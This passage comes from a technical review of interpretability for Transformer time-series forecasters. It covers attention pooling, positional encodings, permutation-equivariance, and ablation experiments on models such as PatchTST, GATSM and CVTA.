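Both the encoder and the head differ, so these figures don't isolate the head's effect. Rehman and Mondal also swapped heads while keeping the encoder fixed. Averaging the top tenth instead of everything raised the ranking score from 0.719 to 0.778 on one encoder and from 0.733 to 0.765 on another. These were single runs, but the gains are at least twice the usual variation between runs. The accuracy gains were too small to distinguish from that variation.

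The explanation itself adds very few parameters. Replacing MILLET's conjunctive head with mean pooling would remove only 1,041 of the model's 423,707 parameters. On 85 real datasets, the smaller SEA-Net was slightly less accurate than MILLET (0.810 against 0.827). Those datasets have no marked time points to check the explanations against.

SEA-Net's published scores do not preserve the exact sum, because they cover all the time points, including the nine tenths left out of the average. A time point can therefore have a positive score even if it added nothing to the prediction. Setting the unused scores to zero would fix this.

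### Why a score per time point is not a score per reading

All of these heads score final vectors, and a final vector can depend on much more than the reading at its own position. Rehman and Mondal rely on their encoder's limited view to keep the scores local. Their layer list allows a check. The smaller encoder begins with a filter seven steps wide, followed by eight filtering stages whose widest filters have 23 taps, at spacings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, with two stages at each spacing. The widest view is

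$$7 + 2\times 22\times(1+2+4+8) = 667$$

steps, or about two thirds of the series. WebTraffic has a reading every ten minutes, so the score for noon on Wednesday can depend on anything from early Monday morning to Friday evening. Nearby readings may well matter most, but the score doesn't show whether they did. The gated encoder goes further, because it rescales its channels using an average over the entire series, which makes every score depend on every reading.

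A Transformer has no such limit unless a mask restricts it, since one attention layer lets each position draw on the full window. Rehman and Mondal cite this and the computation required as reasons for not using a Transformer. The objection is sound and applies to any Transformer forecaster whose head scores tokens. The table for mean pooling showed the effect on a small scale, where the third token raised the forecast but the third reading lowered it.

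This also limits what deletion tests on such a model can show. Deleting the reading at a high-scoring position changes the scores at that position and many others, so a large effect on the output doesn't confirm that the original score measured that reading's influence.

### An additive model

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, avoid the mixing by changing the encoder. Their model, GATSM, passes every reading through a small network that sees only that one number, so nothing from other hours or variables gets in. A single attention layer then weights the results. For variable $m$ at step $u$, with $K$ attention heads, the contribution to the output at step $t$ is

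$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{k,t,u}\; f_m(x_{u,m})\; w_{k,m},$$

where $f_m$ is the small network's function for that variable, $a_{k,t,u}$ the attention weight and $w_{k,m}$ an output coefficient. The contributions add up to the output exactly. They have signs, and each belongs to one reading. The positional encoding enters only the attention scores, so the value path contains no position part.

GATSM's accuracy relative to an ordinary Transformer varies a lot between datasets. On air-quality data, GATSM explained 58% of the variance and the Transformer 71%. On a small energy dataset, GATSM explained 49% and the Transformer 26%, probably because the Transformer overfitted. GATSM had the best average rank of 16 models over eight datasets. Kim and colleagues attribute its weaker results to interactions between variables, which an additive model can't represent. If demand rises on days that are both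 hot and humid, for example, GATSM has to split the rise into one part for heat and another for humidity. Most of the eight tasks were classification or the estimation of a single value, so the ranking is weak evidence about 24-hour forecasts.

GATSM's contributions are exact, but they don't measure how the forecast would change if a reading were removed, because that reading's attention weight would be redistributed among the others. Kim and colleagues also present the attention weights alone as the importance of each time step, which leaves out the part of the formula that makes their model informative. A grid operator would do better to plot the full product.

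### A forecaster of nuclear accidents

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Transformer forecaster with attention pooling that imitates a slow simulation code for severe reactor accidents. The model predicts the next values of ten quantities, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, from ten past states spaced 15 minutes apart. It then feeds these predictions back in and repeats until it has covered 72 hours. A linear output follows the pool, so each forecast is an exact sum with one term for each of the ten final vectors.

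When Jeong and colleagues replaced the pooling head with a last-state head, the median $R^2$ fell from 0.919 to 0.461, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting each quantity's average. This is strong evidence that the earlier final states contain something the last one lacks. It doesn't show that the learned weights caused the improvement, since a plain average would also have used all ten states.

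They then compared the two kinds of weight in 42 accident scenarios:

- **Self-attention.** In the last layer, the latest position's attention, averaged over heads, peaked on the latest step itself about 95% of the time in the median scenario. It concentrated there more strongly when conditions were changing fast.
- **Pooling weights.** These tended to be larger around abrupt events. Their rank correlation with how fast the plant's state was changing was positive in 38 of the 42 scenarios, with a median of 0.27.

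On its own, the self-attention map suggests that the model uses little besides the present. The pooling weights, which are closer to the output, suggest otherwise. Still, a correlation of 0.27 is weak. Each state appears in up to ten overlapping windows, and Jeong and colleagues kept only its largest weight across them, which favours sharp peaks.

They say that the pooling weights tend to follow physically meaningful events and are a better basis for interpretation than the self-attention rows, because the pooling weights enter the prediction directly. They cite the 2019 dispute, call their findings "descriptive evidence" and do not claim a causal account. They analyzed an older version of the model, trained only on true past states, rather than the version behind their main results. In the scenario where that older model had the highest average error, the pooling weights did not reflect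 the safety action that had pushed the plant outside the range of the training data.

The correlation compares the weights with the plant's behaviour but leaves out what the weights multiply. All ten predicted quantities share one set of pooling weights, so the weights can't show why the core temperature forecast rose while the water level forecast fell. Multiplying each weight by $w\cdot z_t$ for the quantity in question would give each final state's exact contribution to the forecast, with little extra computation. However, a final state can combine information from several time steps. Because the model masks future steps, the first state in a window contains information only from its own step, while the tenth can contain information from all ten.

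Pooling weights are also harder to trace to original inputs when a forecaster takes its own predictions as input. The window covers only 2.25 hours, so after ten predictions, every pressure, temperature and water level in it is a predicted value. Only the on/off signals for pumps and safety actions still come from the simulation. A large pooling weight on an event at hour 20 therefore points to something the model predicted. Tracing that back to the ten initial states would mean following the contributions through dozens of earlier forecasts.

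## What changes when positional encodings and pooling are removed

Positional encodings mix time with value, and pooling merges the final tokens, so there is reason to build a forecaster without either. Removing the encoding but keeping mean pooling may leave a Transformer with no information about the order of the readings, but if a flatten head replaces the pooling, the model can still use that order.

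### Why the order disappears

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ contains the same tokens as $X$ in a different order. The network computes each query, key and value vector from a single token, so these become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The score matrix becomes

$$(PQ)(PK)^\top = P\,QK^\top P^\top,$$

which is the old matrix with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. The softmax handles each row separately, and reordering the entries of a row only reorders the resulting weights. The weight matrix $A$ therefore becomes $PAP^\top$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, the output is

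$$(PAP^\top)(PV) = P\,(AV).$$

Shuffling the tokens has shuffled the outputs and done nothing else, so attention is permutation-equivariant. Residual connections and feed-forward layers act on each token separately, so a whole stack of layers has the same property. Mean pooling then averages the final vectors $Z$:

$$\tfrac1N \mathbf 1^\top (PZ) = \tfrac1N \mathbf 1^\top Z,$$

because every column of $P$ contains exactly one 1. The pooled vector is permutation-invariant, and so is any forecast that the network computes from it.

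An attention head whose queries, keys and values are the readings themselves outputs 2.58, 2.85 and 2.95 for the rising series 1, 2, 3, with an average of 2.79. For the falling series 3, 2, 1, it outputs the same numbers in reverse, so the average is again 2.79. Most people would forecast 4 after the first series and 0 after the second. If the two series were equally common, a model that forecasts from this average would minimize its squared error by forecasting 2 for both. PatchTST's rescaling of each window wouldn't help, because both series have the same mean and spread.

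A flatten head produces different results for the two series. With position weights of −1, 0 and 1, the same outputs give 0.37 for the rising series and −0.37 for the falling one.

### The four combinations

The table assumes one reading per token, attention in both directions, and no other source of information about time.

| Encoding | Head | What the model can compute | What attention can depend on | Where time enters | What a score for a past hour means |
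|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Mean pooling | Forecasts that depend on order | Readings and positions | Tokens or attention scores | The effect of a reading and its position, which are hard to separate |
| Kept | Flatten | Forecasts that depend on order | Readings and positions | Tokens or attention scores, and the head | The same, with timing in two places |
| Removed | Mean pooling | Only forecasts that ignore order, such as ones based on the average or the peak | Readings | Nowhere | The effect of a value, whenever it occurred |
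| Removed | Flatten | Many forecasts that depend on order, but not all | Readings | The head | The effect of a reading, given the fixed weights for its position |

In the third case, a heat map over time is misleading even if every number in it is right, because the model's forecast doesn't depend on when each reading occurred. Suppose a meter read 50 kWh at 3 a.m. on Tuesday and again at 6 p.m. on Friday. Because the readings are equal, gradients and Shapley values must give both hours the same score, provided the baseline is the same for every hour.

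The fourth case has a simple formula. Without an encoding, the final vector at position $i$ can depend only on its own reading and on the set $S$ of readings in the window, in no particular order. With a linear flatten head,

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i\cdot g(x_i, S).$$

All the timing is in the fixed weights $w_i$, which anyone with access to the network can inspect.

The formula also limits what the model can learn. Suppose a window has four readings, and the right forecast is 10 kWh higher if demand rose in both halves of the window. For any model of this form,

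$$f(1,2,3,4) + f(2,1,4,3) = f(1,2,4,3) + f(2,1,3,4),$$

because both sides put the same readings in the same positions overall. But only the first of these four windows should get the extra 10 kWh, so the two sides can't be equal. The model can add up evidence from separate hours, but it can't learn this particular combination. An encoding or a nonlinear head would remove the limit.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that positional encodings stop attention weights from being a pure measure of similarity between tokens. Removing the encoding makes the weights depend on content alone, but they still don't quite measure similarity. In the example with 1, 2 and 3, every query gives most of its weight to the reading of 3, even the query from the reading of 1, because a reading can receive more weight for being large.

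### PatchTST without its encodings

In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) set the positional encodings of two trained networks to zero without retraining them. The accuracy of a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and classifies it, fell from 89.8% to 32.4%. The squared error of PatchTST, which has nearly the same architecture, stayed at 0.142.

They attribute the difference to PatchTST's flatten head, which can still tell last night's patch from last Monday's when attention can't.

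This is good evidence that the trained PatchTST didn't need its encodings to keep its average accuracy. Zeroing a component usually does some damage just by putting the network in an unfamiliar state, so an unchanged error would be hard to explain if the model needed the encodings. But an average can hide changes in individual forecasts. If half the forecasts got slightly better and half got slightly worse, the error could still be 0.142, and a grid operator couldn't tell from it whether the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow had changed.

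The experiment also doesn't prove that the flatten head is the reason, because ViT and PatchTST differ in their data and task as well as in their heads. A more direct test would be to train PatchTST with mean pooling and then zero its encodings. Another possible explanation is that PatchTST's attention weights matter little, so any positional information in them can't matter much either. When Liang and colleagues replaced those weights with a plain average, accuracy barely fell. The two explanations could both be true, since the head can supply the order even if attention makes little use of it.

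Liang and colleagues also compared the positional encodings with one another. Neighbouring patches have similar encodings in ViT, but in PatchTST the similarity between encodings is unrelated to the distance between patches. They conclude that PatchTST's attention uses no positional information. The zeroing test is better evidence for this than the comparison, which is weak because unrelated vectors can still identify positions.

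Other heads preserve less information about order. With a last-state head and no encoding, the model can distinguish the latest reading from the rest, but shuffling the other 167 hours would leave the forecast unchanged. With a class token, the forecast would stay the same even if all 168 hours were shuffled. We therefore can't assume that PatchTST's result applies to every forecaster that uses patches or attention.

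### How order gets back in

A model without positional encodings may still have information about the order of its inputs, because the proof above relies on conditions that many forecasting models don't meet.

Without positional encodings, a transformer with mean pooling can't detect the order of its inputs if every token can attend to every other. A causal mask changes this because it stops tokens from attending to later ones, and it stays in place when the tokens are reordered. If a head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, the rising series 1, 2, 3 produces the running averages 1, 1.5 and 2, which mean pooling turns into 1.5. The falling series 3, 2, 1 produces 3, 2.5 and 2, which pool to 2.5, so the model can distinguish the two. The first reading also gets 61% of the total weight and the last gets 11%, because more tokens can attend to the first. An attention map averaged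 over queries would show the same tilt towards early hours, whatever the data.

Language models use this. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) found that causal models trained without encodings were competitive with ordinary ones, and that probes could recover positions from their internal vectors. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) proved that such models can in principle represent both absolute and relative positions.

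A network that can represent positions won't necessarily learn to. Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained a causal Transformer to run simulated experiments, for example by choosing a drug's infusion rate each hour from the measurements so far. Their score is a lower bound on how much the experiment reveals about the unknown quantities, measured in nats, a unit of information. Retraining without positional encoding lowered the score by 0.35 nats, while replacing attention with an ordinary network that takes the history joined end to end as its input lowered it by only 0.03. In this task, which is not forecasting, the order of the inputs mattered far more than attention, and the causal mask didn't make up for the missing encoding.

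Patches also preserve the order of the readings inside them. If each token holds two readings, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes (1, 2) and (3, 4), while its reverse becomes (4, 3) and (2, 1). Because these tokens differ, even a pooled model can distinguish the rising series from the falling one, but it can't determine which patch came first. PatchTST's patches also overlap, so attention could in principle recover their order by matching the shared readings, without any positional encoding.

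Convolutional embeddings work similarly. Informer, an early forecasting Transformer that Kim and Kim examined, builds each token from three neighbouring time steps. Autoformer and FEDformer also use convolutional embeddings, according to Liang and colleagues' survey. With filter weights of −1, 0 and 1, the middle token is 2 for the rising series and −2 for the falling one, so the token encodes the direction of change before attention begins.

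Calendar features can also act as a positional encoding. In a one-week window, the hour and the day of the week together identify every time step, so a forecaster that receives both still has information about position after its explicit positional encoding is removed.

The proof also provides a way to check whether order information enters a mean-pooled model by a hidden route. The first test shuffles the tokens between the embedding and the first layer. If the forecast changes by more than rounding error, order is entering later, probably through a mask. If the forecast stays the same, the second test shuffles the raw readings instead. A change in this test points to the embedding or to information attached to particular time slots. Calendar features need a separate test that moves the readings but leaves the dates in place, because the dates would otherwise move with their tokens.

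### When the tokens are variables

Permutation-equivariance is a defect when the tokens are hours, but it suits iTransformer, whose tokens are whole variables. Zhang and colleagues observe that swapping two variables does not change what the input means. The order of the demand and temperature columns in a table, for example, is arbitrary.

Such a model preserves the order of the readings because its embedding has a separate weight vector for each time step. If $E_t$ is the vector for hour $t$ and $x_t$ is the reading at that hour, a variable's token is $\sum_t x_t E_t$ plus a constant. The embedding works like a flatten head placed at the front of the network. The token is an exact sum over hours, which is convenient for attribution, though the later layers are nonlinear.

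A positional encoding in iTransformer labels variables instead of times. Zhang and colleagues added one, and it made little difference. On weather data the squared error was 0.258 without an encoding, 0.255 with a sinusoidal one and 0.253 with a learned one. On electricity data the figures were 0.178, 0.174 and 0.176, in the same order. The small gain could come from distinguishing the variables, but it doesn't show whether information about when a reading occurred improves forecasts.

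Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2024) similarly use attention between products in *Inter-Series Transformer*. Their model forecasts demand for medical devices, and its first layer lets each product's recent sales attend to those of all the others. In their plotted example, a few high-volume products receive most of the attention, and products with sparse sales attend to them heavily. The authors take this as support for their hypothesis that the layer helps sparse series learn from larger ones. That may be right, but larger sales figures also tend to produce larger dot products, as the reading of 3 did above. Unless the model rescales sales first, high-volume products could receive most of the attention without being especially useful for the forecast.

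### Forecasters trained without an encoding

Retraining without an encoding has helped some forecasters and badly damaged others.

Cristian and colleagues, who report one of the better results, dropped the positional encoding because they argue that adding one "corrupts" the original input. They instead gave the model two numbers for each month, the year on a logarithmic scale and the month of the year. The table compares this with a version that has an encoding and treats the date as a set of categories. The error is the total absolute error as a share of total demand. The bias measures how far the average forecast is from average demand, with more weight on high-volume products.

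| Months ahead | Error with encoding | Error without | Bias with encoding | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 31.0% | 25.7% | | |
| 4–12 | 53.7% | 50.8% | 1,402 | 1,633 |
| 13–24 | 59.3% | 58.1% | 597 | 1,039 |

Errors fell at every range, most in the short term, but the bias got worse. The comparison adds date features as well as dropping the encoding, so the improvement could come from the date features alone.

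Removing the positional encodings changes little for attribution. Cristian and colleagues describe a linear layer that maps the numerical inputs to a longer vector. If sales and dates go through it together, the result is the sum of a vector for sales and a vector for the date. The date vector is effectively an added positional encoding, and it still goes into the value vectors.

Heidenreich, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos (2024), in *Deconstructing Recurrence, Attention, and Gating*, also left out the usual positional encoding. They trained Transformers and recurrent networks to forecast chaotic systems, including a simplified model of the atmosphere, and found that absolute positional encodings made it harder for the Transformers to converge. But their Transformers still had positional information from a causal mask and a relative bias added to the attention scores.

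Heidenreich and colleagues also found that a bias that depends only on the gap between time steps performed about as well as one that also depends on the readings, and the simpler bias is easier to interpret. In recurrent networks with an attention layer, adding a relative bias made the forecasts marginally worse. Recurrent networks read their inputs in order, so they presumably already had the information about position.

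Removing the positional encoding did the clearest harm in Zhang and colleagues' standard Transformer, in which each token is one time step. They trained the model on weather data with and without a sinusoidal encoding. In the example they show, the squared error was 0.32 with the encoding and 0.85 without it.

They also plotted how much attention each time step received in the first layer, summed over all queries. With the encoding, the last few steps and the peaks stood out. Without it, they report, most steps received very high attention. That can't be literally true, because each query's weights sum to one, so the totals must average one per time step. More likely, attention became less selective. They also assume that the last few steps and the peaks are the ones that should matter. This judgement about plausibility is risky, because in their own example the model with the encoding gave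 high attention to a peak that was only noise.

Most of these results fit the explanation that a positional encoding is unnecessary when something else in the network supplies the order. PatchTST has its flatten head, the medical-device model has its dates, and recurrent networks have their recurrence. The experiment-design network is a reason not to rely on this explanation too much, since it had a causal mask and still did much worse without an encoding.

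### Zeroing a part or retraining without it

Liang and colleagues zeroed the positional encodings of a trained PatchTST, which tests how much an existing network relies on them. Zhang and colleagues trained a Transformer without positional encodings, which tests how well a network can do without them. Retraining produces a different model, so an explanation of the retrained network does not explain the original one.

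Kim and Kim did both to PatchTST's attention. The table shows averages over eight datasets. The last column shows the gain, in percentage points, in how easily linear probes could decode properties such as a patch's volatility after the first feed-forward layer.

| Model | Squared error | Change | Gain across the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PatchTST | 0.2305 | | 20.4 |
| Attention zeroed after training | 0.2636 | +14.4% | 27.4 |
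| Trained without attention | 0.2352 | +2.0% | 28.8 |

The second row shows that the trained network relied on its attention, but the third shows that a network trained without attention did almost as well. The rows suggest different conclusions about how much attention matters because they test different models.

Kim and Kim suggest that much of the damage from zeroing comes from a mismatch, because the later layers were trained on inputs that included attention's output. On one dataset, ETTm2, the probes detected almost no contribution from attention, yet zeroing it raised the error by 11.4%. Retraining removes the mismatch, but it also lets the rest of the network learn another way to do whatever attention was doing, so the experiment can't show which of these effects repaired the forecasts.

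ViT's fall to 32.4% likewise shows only that the trained network depended on its encodings. An image Transformer trained without them from the start might do considerably better, so the result doesn't show that image classification requires them.

Averaging or shuffling the position vectors would cause less of a mismatch than zeroing them. Replacing every vector with the average of them all removes the order but keeps any constant that the later layers depend on. Shuffling the vectors between positions gives each token an encoding that appeared in training, but at the wrong position. If zeroing makes the forecasts worse and averaging doesn't, the network was probably relying on the constant and not on the order.

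Removing a component without reducing accuracy can also mislead if another component can supply the same information. If a PatchTST could get the order of its patches from either its positional encodings or its head, removing either one alone would not make its forecasts worse. Leave-one-out attribution has the same weakness when two readings carry the same information.

### Should a forecaster be simplified so that people can read it?

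The best argument for simplifying is that it can make attributions exact. A PatchTST trained without attention has no mixing between patches before the head, so its forecast is

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i\cdot g_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is now a whole patch and $g_i$ is what the layers compute from it at that position. Each term belongs to one patch and has a sign. Changing a patch changes its own term and no other, so the problem of attention moving to other hours disappears. Two complications remain: neighbouring patches share readings, and a change in one reading alters the rescaling of the whole window. In exchange for all this, the average error rises by 2.0%, and by no more than 5.4% on any of Kim and Kim's datasets. Many utilities would accept that.

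Smaller simplifications can also help, such as those that gave Ouyang and colleagues a fixed reference for their attributions. Yıldırım's single-layer PatchTST with rotary encoding also kept its accuracy, but Yıldırım had changed the normalization too, so the result supports the changes in combination rather than any one of them.

The main objection is that the explanation applies only to the simplified model. This isn't a problem if a utility replaces its old forecaster with the simple one, because the explanation then describes the forecasts it uses. But if the utility keeps the old forecaster in service and uses the simple one only to explain it, the formula above is exact for the simple forecaster, not for the one in use. Similar average errors are weak evidence that the explanation carries over, since two equally accurate forecasters can rely on different hours.

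Removing positional encodings can also reduce accuracy, and some models lose more than PatchTST does. Zhang and colleagues' Transformer had more than twice the error without its encoding. The choice of head also involves a tradeoff. Jeong and colleagues preferred attention pooling for their nuclear forecaster because mean and max pooling don't record which steps contributed. A flatten head would keep every step separate, but it needs a fixed window length.

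Removing the encoding can make the effect of timing harder to separate from that of the readings. Demand is usually low at 3 a.m., so a network without a time input may learn to treat a low reading as a sign of night. The score for that reading would then include the effect of the hour, and no formula could split the two because the network doesn't represent them separately. With an added encoding, an analyst can at least compute the position part separately in the first layer. A grid operator who wants to know whether the reading or the hour raised the forecast is probably better off with a model that has a separate input for time than with one that has no encoding.

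## What tests on trained forecasters show

Tests of attention on trained forecasters have examined different claims, so their conclusions can seem to conflict. Attention can have a stable pattern, respond to the input, affect the output or explain a particular output, and a model can pass a test for one of these properties while failing a test for another. Akamatsu and Yamanaka found that the most attended hour was a poor guide to the forecast peak. Liang and colleagues found that replacing the attention weights hardly changed accuracy. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, concluded that their model's weights are faithful.

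### Attention and the time of peak demand

Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether the attention weights in their demand forecaster indicate the predicted time of the daily peak. The model's class token supplies one query over tokens for the coming 24 hours. Each token holds four weather variables for each of three places in Panama and three calendar entries. They averaged the attention weights over eight heads, took the hour with the largest average and measured how far it was from the hour of the actual peak. The test covered the 31 days of January 2019, which they had kept out of training.

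| Signal | Median error in peak time | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Demand one week earlier | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Largest attention weight | 5 hours | 0% |

The forecast peak was closer to the actual peak on 27 days and the attention peak on 2, with 2 ties.

If the weights are nearly equal, the largest one means little, so they also measured how much attention fell within an hour of the peak. For a peak at hour $c$, away from either end of the day,

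$$\text{Lift}(c) = \frac{a_{c-1}+a_c+a_{c+1}}{3/24},$$

where $a_h$ is the weight on hour $h$, and uniform attention gives a lift of 1. The lift was 1.16 around the actual peak, 1.11 around the forecast peak and 1.14 around the previous week's peak. The second figure matters most, because an explanation of a forecast should follow the forecast even when the forecast is wrong. It means that the three hours around the forecast peak received about 13.9% of the attention, when equal weights would have given them 12.5%.

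The daily attention profiles had an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean profile, which rose and fell smoothly over the day. To test whether this pattern depended only on position, Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the 12 weather entries in every token with their training averages. The profile became almost uniform, and the lift around the actual peak fell from 1.16 to 1.00.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka conclude that the weights respond to the weather, which seems right, though replacing the weather with average values was almost bound to flatten the attention profile. The calendar entries cover holidays and school periods, so they presumably stay the same all day. With average weather, the 24 tokens become nearly identical, and attention gives identical tokens identical weights unless a positional encoding separates them. The probe is therefore good evidence against a fixed pattern by position,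 but it can't show which weather variables matter. Akamatsu and Yamanaka also report the replacement's effect only on the attention, not on the forecasts.

### Why stable attention can miss the peak

Temperature follows a similar curve on most days. Attention that tracks temperature will therefore look similar from day to day and flatten when the weather inputs are removed, even if it is unrelated to the timing of the peak.

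The model may get the timing from past demand instead. Repeating last week's peak hour did as well as the model on both measures, so past demand contains enough information to predict the peak hour as well as the model does. That information reaches the output through the image of past demand, which the 24 attention weights don't cover. The class token also passes through several more Transformer blocks between this attention step and the output head.

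The peak hour isn't necessarily the hour whose weather matters most. Heat at 1 p.m. could raise demand at 3 p.m., and a faithful attribution would then credit the earlier hour. The five-hour gap means that the most attended hour can't be read as the peak hour, but the weather at the attended hour may still have mattered.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained the model three times from different random starting values and compared the runs on 30 days.

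| Training run | Median error of attention peak | Exact matches | Days on which the forecast peak was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 hours | 0% | 26 |
| Second | 6.0 hours | 10.0% | 25 |
| Third | 1.0 hour | 16.7% | 22 |

In every run, the forecast had a median error of zero and beat attention. But in the third run, the attention peak was within an hour of the actual peak on at least half of the days, so a developer who had trained only that network could easily have concluded that attention shows where the peak is. The lift around the actual peak also varied between runs, from 1.12 to 1.56.

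The gap between the attention peak and the forecast peak had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the error in peak time, so a large gap was not a useful warning of a bad forecast.

The evidence comes from one month in one country, and consecutive windows share six of their seven days of history, so the 31 days are not independent. The model also received the actual weather, whereas a grid operator would have only a weather forecast. Finally, the model used a single query. If a forecaster has a separate query for each future hour, as the Temporal Fusion Transformer does, its attention might follow its outputs more closely.

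### Replacing the attention weights

Liang and colleagues tested whether forecasters need learned attention weights by training PatchTST with three substitutes. With zero weights, the attention layer adds nothing. With an identity matrix, each patch attends only to itself, so the value and output matrices still operate but no information moves between patches. With uniform weights, every patch receives the same average of all the value vectors.

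The table gives the squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead on three standard datasets. The first two contain readings from electrical equipment.

| Attention weights | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.404 | 0.174 | 0.162 |
| Zero | 0.384 | 0.174 | 0.152 |
| Identity | 0.381 | 0.174 | 0.152 |
| Uniform | 0.392 | 0.175 | 0.154 |

This comparison covered five datasets at four forecast lengths. In all 20 cases, the error of the version with zero attention was no higher than the ordinary model's.

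The improvement may be partly an artefact of the settings. In a separate experiment on embeddings, Liang and colleagues report that an ordinary PatchTST had an error of 0.383 on ETTh1 and 0.163 on ETTm2. This is level with the zero-attention version on ETTh1 and better on ETTm2. It is therefore safer to conclude that attention made little difference than that it did harm. Kim and Kim's result, a 2.0% higher error for a PatchTST trained without attention, is consistent with this. Liang and colleagues' figures for iTransformer are identical to their PatchTST figures, including the error bars, so they can't count as separate evidence.

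In another experiment they lengthened the patches until one patch covered the whole input window, and accuracy barely changed. The model then has a single token, whose attention weight is always 1, so an attention map gives no information about which time steps mattered.

### Disturbing attention after training

Since a retrained network may learn another way to do the same job, Liang and colleagues also altered the attention of a network that they had already trained:

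$$A = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\varepsilon\right)+\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\mathbf 1 .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise scaled to the spread of the attention scores, $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moves the weights towards a plain average. The forecasts stayed accurate even when the noise or the averaging completely changed the weights. A similar disturbance to the feed-forward layers sharply increased the error.

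This seems to contradict Kim and Kim, who zeroed the attention of a trained PatchTST and saw the error rise by 14.4%, but the two tests disturb the network differently. Zeroing removes the attention layer's whole output, which later layers were trained to use. Liang and colleagues' version always leaves some weighted average of the value vectors, and a network could need that average without needing any particular set of weights.

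The comparison with the feed-forward layers is less convincing. The softmax turns even very noisy scores into weights that sum to one, so the attention output can't leave the range of the value vectors. Feed-forward layers have no such limit, so the same nominal amount of noise may disturb them much more.

*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) suggests that attention might matter so little because it compresses the history into a context-dependent average. In a series with simple dynamics, the next value depends on a few recent values at fixed distances, which this averaging can obscure. The paper also suggests that feed-forward layers may be key to accuracy but leaves that question to future work.

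### What is left for an attention map to explain

If uniform attention weights give the same accuracy, the learned weights aren't needed for accuracy, but they may still affect individual forecasts. Suppose actual demand is 50 kWh and the model forecasts 48 kWh with its learned weights and 52 kWh with uniform ones. Both forecasts are off by 2 kWh, but they differ from each other by 4 kWh because of the weights, so an explanation of the 48 kWh forecast would need to include the learned weights.

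Average error can't distinguish this case from one where the forecast stays at 48 under both sets of weights. In the second case, an attention map doesn't explain the forecast, because the forecast doesn't depend on the weights in the map. The average distance between the two forecasts for the same window would distinguish the cases.

Attention did matter in some of Liang and colleagues' tests. The clearest case among the forecasters is Timer, a large pretrained model.

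| Attention weights in Timer | Squared error, electricity | Squared error, traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.133 | 0.350 |
| Uniform | 0.135 | 0.358 |
| Identity | 0.155 | 0.397 |
| Zero | 0.154 | 0.394 |

Timer's error rose by 13% to 17% when its tokens could not exchange information, but by only about 2% when the attention weights were made uniform. Timer's accuracy therefore depends much more on tokens sharing information than on how the weights divide attention among them. An attention map shows only how attention is divided. PatchTST behaved similarly on electricity and traffic data, where zero attention made it slightly worse and uniform attention did not.

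Lag-Llama, another pretrained forecaster, gave mixed results. Uniform attention raised its probabilistic forecasting error from 0.381 to 0.489 on solar power data but lowered it from 0.120 to 0.087 on hospital data. Liang and colleagues report no error bars for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Their image classifier shows that the method can detect when a model relies on its attention weights. Making the weights uniform in all eight blocks cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 33.4%. Changing only the last four blocks cut it to 44.2%, while changing only the first four cut it to 82.1%.

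### Synthetic events that attention did not single out

To test what the attention weights respond to, Liang and colleagues built a series in which they knew which past moments were relevant. It consists of a sine wave, some noise and a triangular pulse every 80 steps. The height of each pulse depends on a hidden state, and the next state depends only on the current one. A good forecaster should locate the latest pulse and use its height to predict the height of the next one.

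PatchTST received 336 time steps as 21 patches, four or five of which contained part of a pulse. In each of its three layers, patches with pulses received nearly the same distribution of attention as patches without them. In the example that Liang and colleagues plot, the latest pulse received almost no attention, and the model forecast a pulse of height 1 instead of the correct 2.

They take this as evidence that attention does not work as expected. I think the result shows a failure of the model but counts slightly in favour of attention maps. The maps suggested that the network was not singling out the pulses, and over 51,200 forecasts the model failed to learn the rule, often giving a height near 1 instead of 3. A developer who looked at the maps would have had a reason to suspect this failure.

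However, the maps would have been a poor guide to how much the network learned. It usually predicted pulses of height 2 correctly. Those pulses follow with certainty from the previous state, so some information about earlier pulses must have reached the output, even though no layer clearly attended to them. This is possible because equal attention still passes on a share of every patch. Liang and colleagues also drew the plotted map from a modified network with one attention head and extra tokens for the forecast period, so it may not describe the standard PatchTST.

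Liang and colleagues blame the embedding, the linear map that turns 16 readings into a vector of 128 numbers. If that vector doesn't represent "a pulse of height 2", queries and keys have nothing useful to match. As evidence, they report that PatchTST's error hardly changed when they froze the embedding at its random starting values, staying at 0.130 on the electricity data. But nonlinear embeddings didn't make learned attention any more useful on the weather data, and they accept that the problem isn't only that the embedding is linear.

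### Masking the most attended variables

Joshi and Hauskrecht reached a more favourable conclusion with CVTA, which forecasts clinical measurements taken at irregular times. CVTA doesn't attend over past time steps. It keeps the latest value of each variable, the time since that measurement and the slope between the last two measurements, and then lets each variable attend to all the others. Its forecast is

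$$\hat y = x + \hat y_r + \hat y_s,$$

where $x$ is the latest value of the variable being forecast, $\hat y_r$ comes from attention over the latest values and $\hat y_s$ from attention over the slopes. The simple design forecasts well, with the lowest errors on three of five datasets.

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the weights by setting the three largest to zero for each forecast, rescaling the rest to sum to one and recording the change in squared error. They then did the same with the three smallest. The data covered 37 variables measured in intensive-care patients.

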